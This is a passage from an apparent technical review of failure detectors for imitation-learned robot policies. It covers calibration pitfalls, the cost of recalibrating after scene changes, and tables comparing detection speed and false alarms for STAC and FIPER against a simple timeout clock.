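Calibrating on the demonstrations used to train an imitation-learned policy avoids collecting new data, but it significantly increased false alarms when Agia and colleagues tried it with STAC. A policy's small errors take it to states slightly different from those in the demonstrations, where it makes further errors. Its successful rollouts therefore have higher anomaly scores than the demonstrations, which violates exchangeability.

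Calibrating on the rollouts that trained the detector causes a similar problem, because a detector tends to give its own training data unusually low scores. For the feature-distance detectors, Agia and colleagues avoided this by comparing each calibration rollout only with the others. Römer and colleagues used the same rollouts to train FIPER's observation detector and to set its thresholds. They acknowledge that their guarantee strictly requires separate sets, but report that using one set for both worked well in practice.

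A change of scene breaks exchangeability. In some of Xu and colleagues' towel tests, thresholds calibrated on ordinary scenes flagged nearly every rollout in the changed scene until the researchers recalibrated them on successful rollouts from that scene.

This remedy takes more work than one would expect from the 17 successes for the crumpled towel. The policy succeeded in 58% of those rollouts, so collecting 17 successes takes about 29 attempts. Only 13 of the 17 were used to set the width. Using 19 for the width, with the data divided in the same proportion, would take 25 successes, or about 43 attempts. Someone has to label every outcome, and the robot fails repeatedly with no working alarm in the meantime. The evidence for the improvement is also limited. The crumpled towel test had only 12 successful rollouts, so each false alarm lowered the true negative rate by about eight points.

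Recalibrating also changes what counts as normal. Including slow or jittery successes raises the threshold, so the detector no longer flags such behaviour. Filtering them out keeps the detector sensitive but causes alarms in some rollouts that would have succeeded.

### Alarms that come too late

An alarm that comes after the task would normally have finished is little more useful than a clock that raises an alarm when a rollout runs too long. Xu and colleagues report how long successful rollouts took in their experiments with STAC, so the two can be compared directly. The clock in the table raises an alarm in any rollout still running when 95% of successes would have finished, assuming that their durations are roughly normally distributed. All figures are simulation steps for tasks without a camera shift.

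| Task | Average success | Clock | STAC, constant threshold | STAC, time-varying threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut on rod | 151 | 184 | 352 | 119 |
| Hammer handover | 469 | 558 | 655 | 313 |
| Frame assembly | 480 | 625 | 662 | 295 |
| Can into bin | 116 | 139 | 384 | 306 |

With a constant threshold, STAC was slower than the clock on all four tasks. With a time-varying threshold, it was faster than the clock on three tasks but more than twice as slow on the can task, so a better threshold can't make up for an anomaly score that hardly responds to the failure. By contrast, logpZO with a time-varying threshold was among the three fastest detectors in seven of eight simulated settings.

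Earlier alarms usually come at the price of more false ones. Römer and colleagues compared three kinds of threshold for FIPER, averaged over their five tasks, with detection time as a share of the longest possible rollout:

| Threshold | Failures detected | Successes without alarm | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 59% | 87% | 45% |
| Time-varying, with guarantee | 72% | 84% | 47% |
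| Separate quantile at each decision, no guarantee | 91% | 65% | 30% |

The threshold without a guarantee caught the most failures and caught them earliest, but it interrupted more than twice as many successful rollouts as either of the other thresholds. Römer and colleagues preferred it because their main measure gives earlier detection a higher score. That choice makes sense if a missed failure can injure someone, but less so if a person has to restart the robot after each interruption.

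The control cycle also limits how fast these detectors can react. In Close Box, the policy makes a decision every 0.8 seconds, and a detector that runs only at those moments can't respond in between. STAC also has to wait for the next plan before it can compare anything. If the gripper opens at the wrong moment, the object will usually hit the floor before the alarm goes off.
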